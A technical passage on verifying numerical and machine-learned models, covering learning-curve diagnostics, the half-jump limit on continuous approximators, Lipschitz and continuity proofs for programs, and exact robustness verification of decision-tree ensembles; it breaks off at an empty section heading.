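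A synthetic model tests only the behaviour it contains. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs has continuous output, so recovering it does not test how the code handles a jump.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots the error on fresh test inputs against the number of training examples, n. If the error is C × n^(−q), then its logarithm is log C − q log n, so on logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −q.

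Suppose a model has test errors of 0.10, 0.071 and 0.050 with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 training examples. The convergence rate is ln(0.10/0.071)/ln 2 = 0.49 over the first doubling and 0.51 over the second, both close to one half, the usual rate for sampling error. If that rate continued, the error at 8,000 examples should be about 0.035, but the measured error is 0.048. The rate over this last doubling is only 0.06, so the error has levelled off.

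To find the cause, the developer can keep the data at 8,000 examples and enlarge the model, then train it for longer. If neither helps, the test outputs may contain noise, which limits how low any model's error can go.

The plateau is also abrupt, whereas a constant floor added to a sampling error would bend the curve gradually. For example, a floor of 0.04 and a sampling error that starts at 0.06 give total errors of 0.100, 0.082, 0.070 and 0.061. Three points on a straight line followed by a sudden stop suggest that something else changed at 8,000 examples. There may have been too few optimisation steps for the larger data set, or the last run may have been unlucky. Each test error is also an estimate from a finite sample, with a confidence interval. I would not accept the plateau until several repeated runs had confirmed it.

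A straight learning curve, like a refinement study, does not show that a model is converging to the right answers. If the same faulty simulator produced both the training and the test data, the learned model will converge smoothly to the simulator's wrong answers.

### Checking each prediction against the equations

Dovelos demonstrates this problem with a simulation of current flowing from an electrode into heart tissue and blood. He put five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct solver. All five faulty versions converged as the grid got finer, so a refinement study would not have revealed any of the bugs. One version insulated a boundary that should have been grounded, and the impedance it computed (the ratio of voltage to current) was only 0.2% from the true value.

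His alternative is to check each output directly against the equations, which also works for surrogates. The surrogate returns a voltage field with the required values on the electrode and the ground, and a current that conserves charge exactly. Any such voltage field gives a lower limit on the impedance, and any such current gives an upper limit. An independent checker computes both limits, allowing for rounding error, so the true impedance of the stated model must lie between them however the surrogate produced its fields.

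Dovelos tested small neural networks that combine a few patterns extracted from earlier solutions. Inside their training range, the guaranteed intervals were at most 0.0021% wide. Outside it, they were 0.3% to 25% wide but still contained the true value every time. He compared them with conformal intervals, which use the errors on held-out examples to set a width that should cover 90% of similar cases. The conformal intervals contained the true value in 17 of 18 tests inside the training range and in none of 14 outside it.

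The method also revealed a large error in a model that looked accurate. A larger network, which predicted the voltage at each grid point separately, had a median error of 0.36 millivolts in a one-volt field on one test, but the impedance calculated from its voltages was 98 to 99% too low. Some grid cells were thinner than 10 nanometres, so tiny voltage errors across them implied large false electric fields. A learning curve for the average voltage error could therefore look good even when the impedance was almost entirely wrong.

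The guarantee requires known equations, and this version requires them to be linear, steady and elliptic, such as those for steady heat flow and electrical conduction. It does not apply to flows with shocks, and a credit model has no governing equation to check against.

### The half-jump theorem

When the target jumps, every continuous model has an error of at least half the jump somewhere, no matter how large the model is or how many examples it has. Suppose the target approaches a from the left of some input x₀ and b from the right, and equals one of these values, say a, at x₀. The size of the jump is |b − a|. Let c be the model's output at x₀. If c is at least half the jump away from a, the error at x₀ is at least half the jump. Otherwise, c is more than half the jump away from b. Just to the right of x₀, the model's output is close to c and the target is close to b, so the error there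 exceeds half the jump.

The average error can still approach zero. If a model approximates a step of height 1 with a linear ramp of width w centred on the step, its average error over inputs from 0 to 1 is w/4, which is 0.0025 for w = 0.01 and 0.00025 for w = 0.001. The largest error is 0.5 in both cases. Two ReLUs can build this ramp at any width, so a steeper ramp needs larger weights but no more units.

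Random tests can easily miss the large errors. With w = 0.01, the error exceeds 0.25 on only 0.5% of the range, so 100 random tests have a 61% chance of missing that region.

A small average error also makes the model harder to test between points. A model with Lipschitz bound L that approximates a jump of size J has an average error of at least J²/(4L), provided its ramp across the jump fits inside the range. Reducing the average error to 0.001 for a step of height 1 therefore requires L to be at least 250. A test with a margin of 0.5 then covers only inputs within 0.002 of the test point.

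The theorem does not restrict models that can themselves jump. A decision tree can place a threshold midway between the nearest training inputs on either side of the step. With n random, noise-free examples, its average error is then about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 for 1,000 examples. This error shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), so a jump in the target need not slow convergence if the model can represent it.

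### Polynomial surrogates and the Gibbs overshoot

Polynomials are continuous, so their worst-case error near a jump is at least half the jump's size, and they also overshoot. For a target that is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, on the range from −1 to 1, the cubic with the smallest mean-square error is 2.8125x − 2.1875x³. It reaches 1.23 at x = 0.65, which overshoots the target by 11% of the jump.

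Raising the degree of a polynomial surrogate moves the peak of its overshoot closer to the jump in the output, but the overshoot settles at about 9% of the jump's height instead of shrinking to zero. This is the Gibbs phenomenon, which also occurs in truncated Fourier series. A surrogate for an output that is always 0 or 1 can therefore return about 1.09 or −0.09 near the jump, and neither is a valid probability.

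When the target has a jump, the root-mean-square error of a polynomial chaos expansion falls roughly like one over the square root of the degree, whereas for a sufficiently smooth target it falls exponentially. A developer who verifies a polynomial chaos code on a smooth problem and then applies it to one with a jump will therefore see a sudden loss of accuracy even if the code has no bug. Sampling error also falls at a square-root rate, so the rate alone does not identify the cause. As in a refinement study, splitting the input range at a known jump restores the fast rate.

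### How large a network needs to be

For ReLU networks, theory also gives a rate for targets with jumps. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, study functions of d inputs, with d at least 2, that are smooth except for jumps across smooth surfaces. The number β measures the smoothness of both the pieces and the surfaces, roughly as the number of derivatives they have. To reach a root-mean-square error of ε, a network needs on the order of

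ε^(−2(d−1)/β)

nonzero weights. They constructed networks of this size with a fixed number of layers. They also proved that no smaller order suffices for the whole class of functions, as long as the number of bits per weight grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

When β = 2, halving the error takes twice as many weights with two inputs and 512 times as many with ten. A convergence test that only enlarges the network would be useless with ten inputs, because the error would barely change across feasible network sizes.

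However, high-dimensional problems may have a simpler structure. If a smooth map first reduces the ten inputs to two features and the jumps depend only on those features, the exponent depends on the number of features rather than the number of inputs. Petersen and Voigtlaender propose this as a model of why networks succeed on tasks such as image classification.

The theoretical result covers only the approximation error. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A measured convergence rate below the theoretical one therefore does not prove that the code has a bug.

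### Learning solutions that contain shocks

Convergence tests are feasible for operator methods, but much of the theory behind these methods assumes smooth solutions. *Nonlinear Reconstruction for Operator Learning of PDEs with Discontinuities* (Lanthaler, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) analyzes them without that assumption. One of its test problems is a rectangular pulse of random height, width and position that moves along a line at constant speed. The model has to predict the pulse at a later time from the initial pulse.

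DeepONet, a widely used operator method, samples the input function at m points and outputs a weighted sum of p fixed functions, with weights that depend on the input. Lanthaler and colleagues proved that its average error on this problem is at least a constant divided by the smaller of m and p. Because the pulse can be anywhere, the best fixed functions are sine and cosine waves, whose sums converge slowly when the target has a jump. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many input points and functions, so the network has to grow about a hundredfold.

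Methods that adapt their building blocks to the input avoid this limit. Lanthaler and colleagues modified DeepONet so that the network can shift and stretch each function, and they proved that a size proportional to 1/ε is then enough for an error of ε. For the Fourier neural operator, which alternates between filtering a function's wave components and applying a nonlinear step at each point, a size proportional to the square of log(1/ε) is enough. Going from an error of 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies that bound by only 2.25. The proofs rely on the fact that three numbers (height, width and position) determine the whole pulse. Both methods also consistently outperformed the original DeepONet in the team's experiments, which included Burgers' equation and the equations of gas flow.

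These rates change what a developer should expect from a convergence test. On the moving pulse, a correct DeepONet can achieve at best first-order convergence in the number of functions, so a developer who expected a faster rate from smooth theory would look for a bug that does not exist. In the proof, the Fourier neural operator still needs an input grid with a number of points proportional to 1/ε, so the error may plateau if the developer enlarges the network without refining the grid.

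*LGNO* (2026), which adds a local branch to a Fourier neural operator to sharpen jumps, says that related methods have limited accuracy near shocks and contact discontinuities. *Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Network Solver for First Order Hyperbolic Nonlinear PDEs* (2026) keeps a conventional grid method and replaces only the formula for the flow between neighbouring cells with a neural network. The developer can therefore still refine the grid, and the paper provides convergence guarantees.

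### ASME's work on a standard

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) does not yet have a standard for testing learned models in this way. Its VVUQ 70 subcommittee works on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for machine learning. According to Wu and colleagues, the subcommittee aims to foster standards for assessing the credibility of machine-learning algorithms in mechanistic and process modelling. ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio*, a brochure from March 2026, includes no VVUQ 70 document. ASME's *VVUQ Symposium 2026 Program and Information* lists a meeting of the subcommittee in May 2026.

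The subcommittee has also turned to a broader framework for judging credibility. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, outlines a proposal in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. The proposal covers only models that predict physical values. Kaizer objects that most existing frameworks rely on past experience and expert judgement, which may miss new kinds of error. His framework instead starts from axioms that any credible model must satisfy, and an assessor decides whether the evidence reasonably supports each one. It treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models in which people have knowledge beyond the current data.

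## Proving that a program responds in proportion to its input

A programmer writes out every step of an ordinary program, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from training data. A tester can therefore use the program's text to derive a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output changes per unit of change in the input. The tester needs this bound before one passed test can cover nearby inputs. Proving it is verification in the software engineer's sense, with a specification that the output must respond in proportion to the input.

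Hamlet concluded in 2002 that mechanically testing programs with loops for continuity was impractical. *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) instead proved continuity from the program text. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) extended the proofs to Lipschitz bounds, and *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) described both methods.

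### Rules for assignments, sequences, branches and loops

A program with branches follows different paths through its code for different inputs. It has the Lipschitz bound K if every path has the bound K on the inputs that follow it and the program's output has no jumps. As the input moves in a straight line from one value to another, the output changes by at most K times the distance moved while the program stays on one path, and it doesn't jump when the program switches paths. The total change is therefore at most K times the total distance. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the converse also holds, so checking the two conditions separately is equivalent to checking the bound for the whole program.

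Four rules cover most programs.

An assignment that uses only sums and products is continuous, and its bound is its steepest slope. The assignment x := 3x + 1 has a bound of 3. The assignment x := x² has no bound over all numbers, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit, but it has a bound of 20 for inputs between 0 and 10.

When two continuous statements run in sequence, the combination is also continuous, and its bound is the product of their bounds. For example, if the first statement multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most 5 and the second multiplies the resulting distance by at most 3, the pair multiplies the original distance by at most 15. For programs with several variables, the analysis keeps a matrix for each statement, with one bound for each pair of input and output variables, and multiplies the matrices of successive statements.

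An if-statement is continuous if both branches are continuous and they return the same result wherever a tiny change in the input could switch the condition. For the condition x > 2, the branches only need to agree at x = 2. The tool checks this with Z3, an automatic theorem prover. The if-statement's bound is the larger of the two branches' bounds.

If each pass through a loop is continuous, any fixed number of passes is too. But a tiny change in the input may make the loop stop one pass earlier or later, so the rule for loops requires that the extra pass leave the output unchanged wherever this can happen. If each pass multiplies a change in its input by at most L, and L is at least 1, then a loop of at most M passes multiplies the change by at most L^M. If L is below 1, the same bound holds for a loop of at least M passes.

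### Three small programs

The two branches of the absolute value program, x and −x, agree at 0, where the condition switches. Within each branch, the output changes by at most 1 times the change in the input. Because the branches also agree at the switch, the same bound holds for the whole program.

Both branches of the step at 0.37 are constant, so each has a bound of 0, and a rule that checked only slopes would give the whole program a bound of 0. The continuity check prevents this mistake. The branches return different values at 0.37, so the proof fails.

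A program from Chaudhuri and colleagues replaces x with x/2 when x > 2 and with −5x + 11 otherwise. The two arms have bounds of 0.5 and 5, and both return 1 at x = 2, so the whole program has a bound of 5. Adding the assignment x := 3x in sequence multiplies the bound by 3, to 15. With a margin of 0.5, one test of the combined program covers inputs within 0.033 of the tested input, compared with 0.1 for the original program alone.

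Multiplying bounds can give a bound that is much too large. Suppose the added statement instead replaces x with 10x − 9 when x < 1 and leaves x unchanged otherwise. Its bound is 10, so multiplying gives 50 for the two together. But the original program never returns a value below 1, so the 10x − 9 branch never runs and the true bound is still 5. A tester who relied on 50 would run ten times as many tests as necessary.

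### Sorting and shortest paths

Many textbook algorithms have a Lipschitz bound despite having many branches. Bubble sort compares neighbouring values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The result of a comparison switches only where the two values are equal, and swapping equal values changes nothing, so the branch causes no jump in the output. The algorithm also does no arithmetic on the values it sorts. If the distance between two arrays is the largest difference between corresponding elements, bubble sort therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

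If every road length on a map with N roads changes by at most r, no shortest distance changes by more than N × r. The shortest route has no such bound. When one route is 10.0 kilometres long and another is 10.1, adding 0.2 kilometres to the shorter one makes the program switch to the other, which may share no roads with the first. A tester can therefore interpolate between tested inputs to estimate the distance, but not the route.

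Proving that Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm is continuous requires an additional rule, because a single pass through its loop is not continuous. Each pass processes the unprocessed place closest to the start, and when two places are tied, a tiny change in one road's length can decide which goes first. But once the program has processed all the tied places, the result is the same whatever order it took them in. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore group the tied passes and prove that each group is continuous, a method they call epoch induction.

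Multiplying the bounds for all the passes through the loop can give Dijkstra's algorithm a bound that grows like 2^N, where N is the number of roads. *Proving Programs Robust* avoids this with a rule for loops that use each element of the input at most once. Each road length enters at most one addition, so changing every length by up to r changes the result by at most N × r.

The tool proved continuity for 11 of 13 algorithms, and quicksort was one of the two failures. The successes included bubble, merge and selection sort, three shortest-path algorithms, and two algorithms that find the network of lowest total weight connecting a set of points. For 9 of the 11, the tool also found the best possible Lipschitz bound. For the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm it gave N² instead of N, although the 2011 paper reports N. For the Floyd–Warshall algorithm the best bound it could find was exponential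 in N³, which is useless to a tester.

Chaudhuri and colleagues chose all 13 algorithms because they are continuous, so the result measures how often the tool finds a proof that exists, not how often programs are continuous. They acknowledge that complete software systems are rarely continuous and suggest looking for continuous modules within them. A programmer may also have to help with the proof by specifying how to group the passes of a loop or supplying a fact that holds on every pass, and the 2011 team rewrote some programs by hand. The checks took between 0.1 and 1.5 seconds for each of nine textbook algorithms.

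The 2011 team also tested its tool on a fragment of a car's transmission controller, which sets two pressures from the speed and the throttle angle. The tool proved a bound for one pressure, which is always 1,000, and reported the other as discontinuous. But the published code sets the gear to 3 or 4 and then sets the second pressure to 1,000 whenever the gear is at least 3, so the second pressure is always 1,000 too. Either the listing contains a misprint or the tool raised a false alarm. The method can raise false alarms because it is sound but not complete, which means it never certifies a false bound but may fail to certify a true one.

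A type system by Reed and Pierce handles lists and other data structures easily, but it assigns an infinite bound to any program with a conditional branch. Jha and Raskhodnikova developed a test that needs to run the program but not read its code. The test can distinguish programs that have a bound of 1 from programs that are far from having it, with a stated probability, but it applies to a much narrower class of programs.

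### Where a Lipschitz bound is too strict

Continuity alone is too weak for most testers, because a continuous function such as a steep sigmoid can still change greatly over a tiny distance. A Lipschitz bound limits that change, but it can rule out programs that work well.

*A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi, 2012) gives an example in which a computer stores only multiples of 2^(−32) and rounds every result down. Dividing by 16 should shrink the difference between two inputs to 1/16 of its size. But two neighbouring inputs, 2^(−32) apart, can produce results that are also 2^(−32) apart after rounding, so the bound on the ratio of output difference to input difference rises from 1/16 to 1.

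The other example is a program that inverts an increasing function g by trial. It starts at y = 0 and adds a small step e until g(y) reaches the input. Suppose g(y) = 2y and e = 0.01. For an input of 1 the program returns 0.50, and for any input just above 1 it returns 0.51. The exact inverse has the bound 0.5, but the program has no bound, even though its output is always within 0.01 of the exact inverse. The proof correctly fails under the loop rule, because an extra pass through the loop at the switching point adds 0.01 to the output.

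Gazeau and colleagues therefore allow a fixed error in addition to the proportional one:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k·|x − y| + ε.

The condition applies only to inputs closer together than a chosen distance. The inversion program satisfies it with k = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. A test that passes with margin m then covers a radius of (m − ε)/k, which is 0.98 for a margin of 0.5, compared with 1 for the exact inverse. The step at 0.37 also satisfies the condition, with k = 0 and ε = 1, but this fixed error is larger than a margin of 0.5, so passing a test with that margin guarantees nothing about nearby inputs.

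### Unstable branches

The proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues assume exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and near a threshold a tiny rounding error can make the program take the wrong side of a conditional. Programmers call this an unstable branch.

Suppose a program adds two numbers and returns 0 if the total is at most 0.3 and 1 otherwise. For the inputs 0.1 and 0.2, it should return 0. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, however, the computed total is slightly more than the stored value of 0.3, so the program returns 1. An error of less than 10^(−16) in the sum therefore changes the output by 1.

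The branch rule shows when an unstable branch is harmless. Suppose the arms have bounds L1 and L2 and agree at the switching point. At a distance u from that point, each arm's value differs from the shared value by at most its bound times u, so the arms differ from each other by at most (L1 + L2) × u. For the program with arms x/2 and −5x + 11, taking the wrong arm adds an error of at most 5.5u, on top of any rounding inside the arm. If the arms disagree at the switching point, a tester can only find the narrow band of inputs where rounding may decide the answer and ask whether the specification allows either result there. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goubault and Putot used automatic program analysis to bound the errors from such branches.

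Checking each branch separately does not work for every program. Pocket calculators, for example, often compute cosines with a method called CORDIC. It starts at an angle of zero and turns by smaller and smaller amounts, upwards if it is below the target angle and downwards otherwise. A rounding error can reverse one turn and so change all the later ones.

Gazeau and colleagues analyse the loop as a whole. The program stops only when its running angle is within e = 10^(−10) of the target, so for two targets a distance r apart, the final running angles are at most r + 2e apart, whatever turns the program took. The remaining step is to show that close running angles give close cosines. They proved this by hand and do not claim that the proof would be easy to automate.

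### Integers and text

Every function of integer inputs is trivially continuous, as with text, but a Lipschitz bound still limits how much the output can change. The simplest way to prove such a bound is to treat the integers as real numbers, which works for sorting. It fails for a program that adds 1 to positive inputs and leaves the others unchanged. This program has a Lipschitz bound of 2 on the integers, since moving the input from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 2, but it has no bound on the real numbers because it jumps at 0. Chaudhuri and colleagues report handling such cases with an extended analysis that checks a slightly weaker condition than continuity.

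For text, the distance has to count changed letters. In *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014) study machines that have finitely many internal states, read a word one letter at a time and write output as they go. A machine has the bound K if the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between their inputs. Suppose distance is the number of positions where two words differ. In one of their examples, changing the first letter of the input changes every letter of the output. This machine has no bound, because the distance between the outputs grows with the length of the word while the distance between the inputs stays at 1. A similar machine, in which the same change affects only the first letter of the output, has the bound 1.

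Whether a program has a bound can depend on how the tester measures distance. Suppose a machine deletes every hyphen. The inputs "xababab" and "-ababab" differ in one position, but the outputs "xababab" and "ababab" differ in all seven, counting the missing last letter. Longer words of this form produce outputs that differ in more positions, so the machine has no bound under this measure. Edit distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of single letters that turn one word into the other. The two outputs are one edit apart, and one edit to any input causes at most one edit to the output, so the machine has the bound 1 under edit distance.

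Henzinger and colleagues proved that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and every K, whether the machine has the bound K. This is true even if the machines are all deterministic. The difficulty comes from machines that write several letters, or none, for each letter they read, so that the output can get arbitrarily far behind or ahead of the input.

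If this gap has a fixed limit, an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, provided a finite-state machine can also compute the distances. For a machine that writes one letter per letter read, the algorithm can run the machine on two inputs side by side, adding K for each position where the inputs differ and subtracting 1 for each position where the outputs differ. The machine violates the bound K exactly when some pair of inputs brings the total below zero. The hyphen-deleting machine's gap has no fixed limit, because a long enough run of hyphens can leave its output any distance behind its input.

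Sometimes it is enough to know whether any bound K exists. For finite words and distances that add up penalties position by position, this question is decidable and lies in co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" has a short proof. If a machine can write several different outputs for the same input, checking a given K is undecidable, even when the machine writes one letter at a time. However, Henzinger and colleagues identify a class of distances between sets of outputs for which an algorithm exists.

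Samanta, Deshmukh and Chaudhuri earlier studied such machines under generalized versions of edit distance. According to Henzinger and colleagues, that work required a proportional response only when the input change was below a threshold that users may not always be able to determine.

### Distances between properties

Even edit distance can measure the wrong thing. Campion and colleagues give the example of a database query that looks up a user by number. If an attacker enters "3 OR 1 = 1" instead of a number, the query returns the whole table. The logical operator in the input matters much more than the number of extra characters.

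They therefore compare properties of the data instead of the raw values. Let η(x) be the property of interest of an input x, and ρ(z) the property of interest of an output z. A program f has Abstract Lipschitz Continuity with constant k if

d(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k·d(η(x), η(y))

for all inputs x and y. The input and output distances d can be different, and each needs only to give zero between any item and itself. Two inputs with the same property must produce outputs at distance zero.

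The main example is a simple malware detector that counts how often the byte "a", which stands for a malicious pattern, occurs in a file. The input property is the file's bytes, regardless of their order, so the distance between "ab" and "ba" is zero even though they are two edits apart. The output property is the range that contains the count, such as 0–9 or 10–19, and the distance between two ranges is the difference between their upper ends.

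This detector has the constant 10. One edit changes the count by at most 1, so the upper end of its range either stays the same or moves by 10. No smaller constant works, because adding one "a" to a file with nine of them moves the range from 0–9 to 10–19. The constant is loose for large changes, since it allows a hundred edits to move the upper end by 1,000 when they can move it by at most 100. A bound that adds a fixed error, like the one Gazeau and colleagues use, would give 109.

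The choice of property can also make a proof impossible. If the input property were only the file's length, the distance between a file of ten "a"s and a file of ten "b"s would be zero, but the detector would put them in different ranges, so no constant would satisfy the definition.

When one program runs after another, their ordinary Lipschitz bounds multiply because both use the same distance for the value passed between them. Abstract constants do not always multiply, because the two programs may use different distances for that value. Suppose two programs both return their input unchanged. The first has the constant 1 when values are measured by the ranges 0–9, 10–19 and so on, and the second has the constant 1 when they are measured exactly. If the programs run in sequence on the inputs 3 and 8, the inputs are at distance zero because they share a range, but the outputs are 5 apart,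 so no constant can bound the output distance by the input distance.

Campion and colleagues therefore add conditions to the proof rules. For programs run in sequence, the output property of one must be compatible with the input property of the next, so that closeness in one implies closeness in the other. For a choice between two arms, the proof needs a limit on how much merging their sets of possible results can increase the distance. For a loop, it needs either a limit on the number of passes or a continuity condition on the distance. If the properties are the raw values, the system reduces to an extended version of Chaudhuri and colleagues' rules.

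The definition also connects Lipschitz bounds with robustness, which means that the output property stays the same for all input changes up to some radius. Campion and colleagues proved that a Lipschitz constant of zero is equivalent to robustness at every radius, and is in general strictly stronger than robustness at one fixed radius. For example, suppose all inputs lie either between 0 and 1 or between 9 and 10, and a classifier gives each group its own label. The classifier is robust at radius 5, since inputs from different groups are at least 8 apart. But 1 and 9 are a finite distance apart and have different labels, so the constant cannot be zero.

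If the distance between any two images is finite, a classifier can have a constant of zero only if it gives every image the same label, so this requirement is too strict for most classifiers. A tester can instead check whether the label stays the same around particular inputs. A classifier with jumps can pass this test as long as those inputs are far enough from its thresholds.

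## Decision-tree ensembles: exact checks of models made of constant pieces

A decision tree's output jumps at its thresholds, so it has no Lipschitz bound. However, a trained tree is a complete list of thresholds and constant outputs, which a tester can use to compute exactly how far an input is from the nearest change of label. This is verification in the software engineer's sense of checking a system against a specification. The specification is usually that the label stays the same within a stated distance of a given input.

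Parnas advised analysing each state separately in systems with a few operating states. This is easy for a single tree, where each constant piece can be treated as a state. Practical models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees and usually have too many pieces to list, so most research is on how to get a definite answer without listing them all.

### One tree

Each internal node of a tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold and passes the input to one of two child nodes. The input eventually reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The comparisons on the way to a leaf restrict each feature to an interval, so the inputs that reach the leaf fill a box and all get the same output.

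Suppose a tree approves a loan only if income is at least 3 and debt is below 2, and an applicant has an income of 2.6 and a debt of 2.7. To reach the approving leaf, income has to rise by at least 0.4 and debt has to fall by more than 0.7. If we measure distance as the largest change in any one feature, the refusal is robust to every change of up to 0.7.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes exactly how far an input must move to change a decision tree's label. The algorithm starts at the root with a box that contains every possible input, narrows one side of the box at each split, and tracks the distance from the given input to the current box. The answer is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different label. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes, regardless of the number of features.

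### Two trees added together

A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained on random samples of the data. Gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier trees and adds up the outputs. In both methods, the sign of the summed outputs can decide the label.

Suppose two trees score loan applicants on a single feature, income in tens of thousands of dollars, and the model approves an applicant when the sum of the two scores is positive.

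| Income | Tree A | Tree B | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Approve |
| From 5 to just below 5.1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Reject |
| 5.1 and above | −1 | +1.5 | 0.5 | Approve |

Raising an applicant's income from 4.9 to 5 flips the decision, and no smaller change does, because the nearest threshold is at 5. Tests at 4.9 and 5.2 would both give a score of 0.5 and miss the rejections in between.

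An ensemble with one input feature is easy to verify exactly, however many trees it has. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have at most 700 thresholds, which cut the line into at most 701 intervals. The tester can evaluate the model once in each interval. But if the 700 thresholds are split evenly among ten features, they cut the input space into 71^10 boxes, or about 3 × 10^18, far too many to evaluate one by one.

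Probably no algorithm can quickly verify the robustness of every tree ensemble. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, credit Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph with proving that this problem is NP-complete. It is quick to check whether a proposed change to an input flips the label, but no known algorithm always finds such a change quickly. An algorithm that did could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that researchers believe to be hard.

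According to Calzavara and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that this hardness largely persists even if every tree has a single split. Verifying single-split trees is easy if distance is the largest change in any one feature, because a verifier can choose the worst value of each feature separately. If distance is the sum of the changes, a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others. Choosing which thresholds to cross then becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

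### Overlapping boxes and cliques

A combination of leaves, one from each tree, determines the ensemble's score. The combination is attainable only if the leaves' boxes share a point, because a single input must reach all of them. To prove that a rejected applicant stays rejected, a verifier needs an upper limit on the score over all attainable combinations near that applicant. For an approved applicant, it needs a lower limit.

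Only three of the lending model's four combinations of leaves can occur. Tree A's +1 requires an income below 5 and tree B's +1.5 requires an income of at least 5.1, so no applicant gets both. A verifier that adds each tree's maximum gets an upper bound of 2.5, although the true maximum score is 0.5. If the lender offered a lower interest rate for scores above 1, no applicant could qualify, but this bound could not prove it.

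Chen and colleagues represent the attainable combinations as a graph. Each node is a leaf whose box comes within the allowed distance of the input, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. An attainable combination is a clique (a set of nodes in which every two are joined by an edge) with one node from each tree.

This works because boxes with sides parallel to the axes all share a point whenever every two of them overlap. Discs lack this property, since three discs can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. On each axis the boxes are intervals, and if every two intervals overlap, the highest lower end is below the lowest upper end, so some value lies in all of them. A verifier therefore only has to compare boxes in pairs.

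For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, finding the highest-scoring clique takes time proportional to the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With two or three features, the second expression is a low-degree polynomial, so exact verification is feasible for many trees. Both expressions are too large to show that it is feasible for a hundred trees and a hundred features.

For larger models, Chen and colleagues compute a bound and then tighten it. The verifier divides the trees into groups of two to four and lists the attainable combinations within each group. Each combination is again a box with a score, so the verifier can treat the group as one larger tree. Adding the groups' maxima gives a tighter bound than adding the trees' maxima. In the lending example, merging the two trees gives the exact maximum of 0.5.

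Merging the groups again tightens the bound further, and merging everything gives the exact answer. The method is therefore complete only at the last level, but it is sound at every level, so the user can stop early and still have a valid bound. The verifier uses a binary search over distances to find the largest one it can certify.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Kantchelian and colleagues had already written the exact problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. This type of encoding also works for many neural networks.

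Each comparison with a threshold gets a variable that is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. In the lending example, let a = 1 if income is below 5, and b = 1 if income is below 5.1. Tree A's output is then 2a − 1 and tree B's is 1.5 − 2b, so the score is

0.5 + 2a − 2b.

Any income below 5 is also below 5.1, so the program includes the constraint a ≤ b. This excludes a = 1 with b = 0, the combination that scores 2.5. A rejection requires a score of at most 0, which leaves only a = 0 with b = 1. The income closest to 4.9 that gives these values is 5. For deeper trees, the program also needs a variable for each leaf, and constraints that make exactly one leaf per tree active and keep it consistent with the comparisons above it.

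Solving the program can take exponential time. Letting a and b take fractional values gives an ordinary linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the distance, but the bound can be very loose. At 4.9 both variables equal 1, and reducing a to 0.75 lowers the score to 0. If the program counts the distance to a threshold in proportion to the change in its variable, the bound is 0.025, a quarter of the true distance.

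Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on gradient-boosted models for nine data sets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the average distance to the nearest change of label and the time per input for four of these data sets.

| Data set | Exact distance | Bound from merging trees | Bound from fractional values | Time, exact | Time, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
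| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

Across the nine data sets, the merging bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact distance. These percentages are approximate because the exact solver was so slow on some models that the team ran it on 50 inputs instead of 500. The fractional program was much looser and often took almost as long as the exact one.

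The exact values also show that relying on an attack to find label changes can make a model seem far more robust than it is. On the web spam model, an attack that searches by querying the model needed an average input change of 0.027, about 35 times the true minimum.

Special training can make tree models considerably more robust. For a 200-tree digit classifier trained this way, the merging method certified correct labels for 78% of test images when every pixel could change by up to 0.2. The method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the exact solver.

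Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran Kantchelian's program on random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. Exact verification time grew exponentially, or like a large power, in both the depth and the number of trees. They also note that researchers usually choose the tolerated distance arbitrarily. They propose finding the distance at which changes to the input make an ordinary forest lose 10% of its accuracy, and using it for all the models in a comparison. A forest with a tenth as many trees may be enough for this estimate, and is 10 to over 1,000 times faster to verify.

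### Ensembles that are cheap to verify by design

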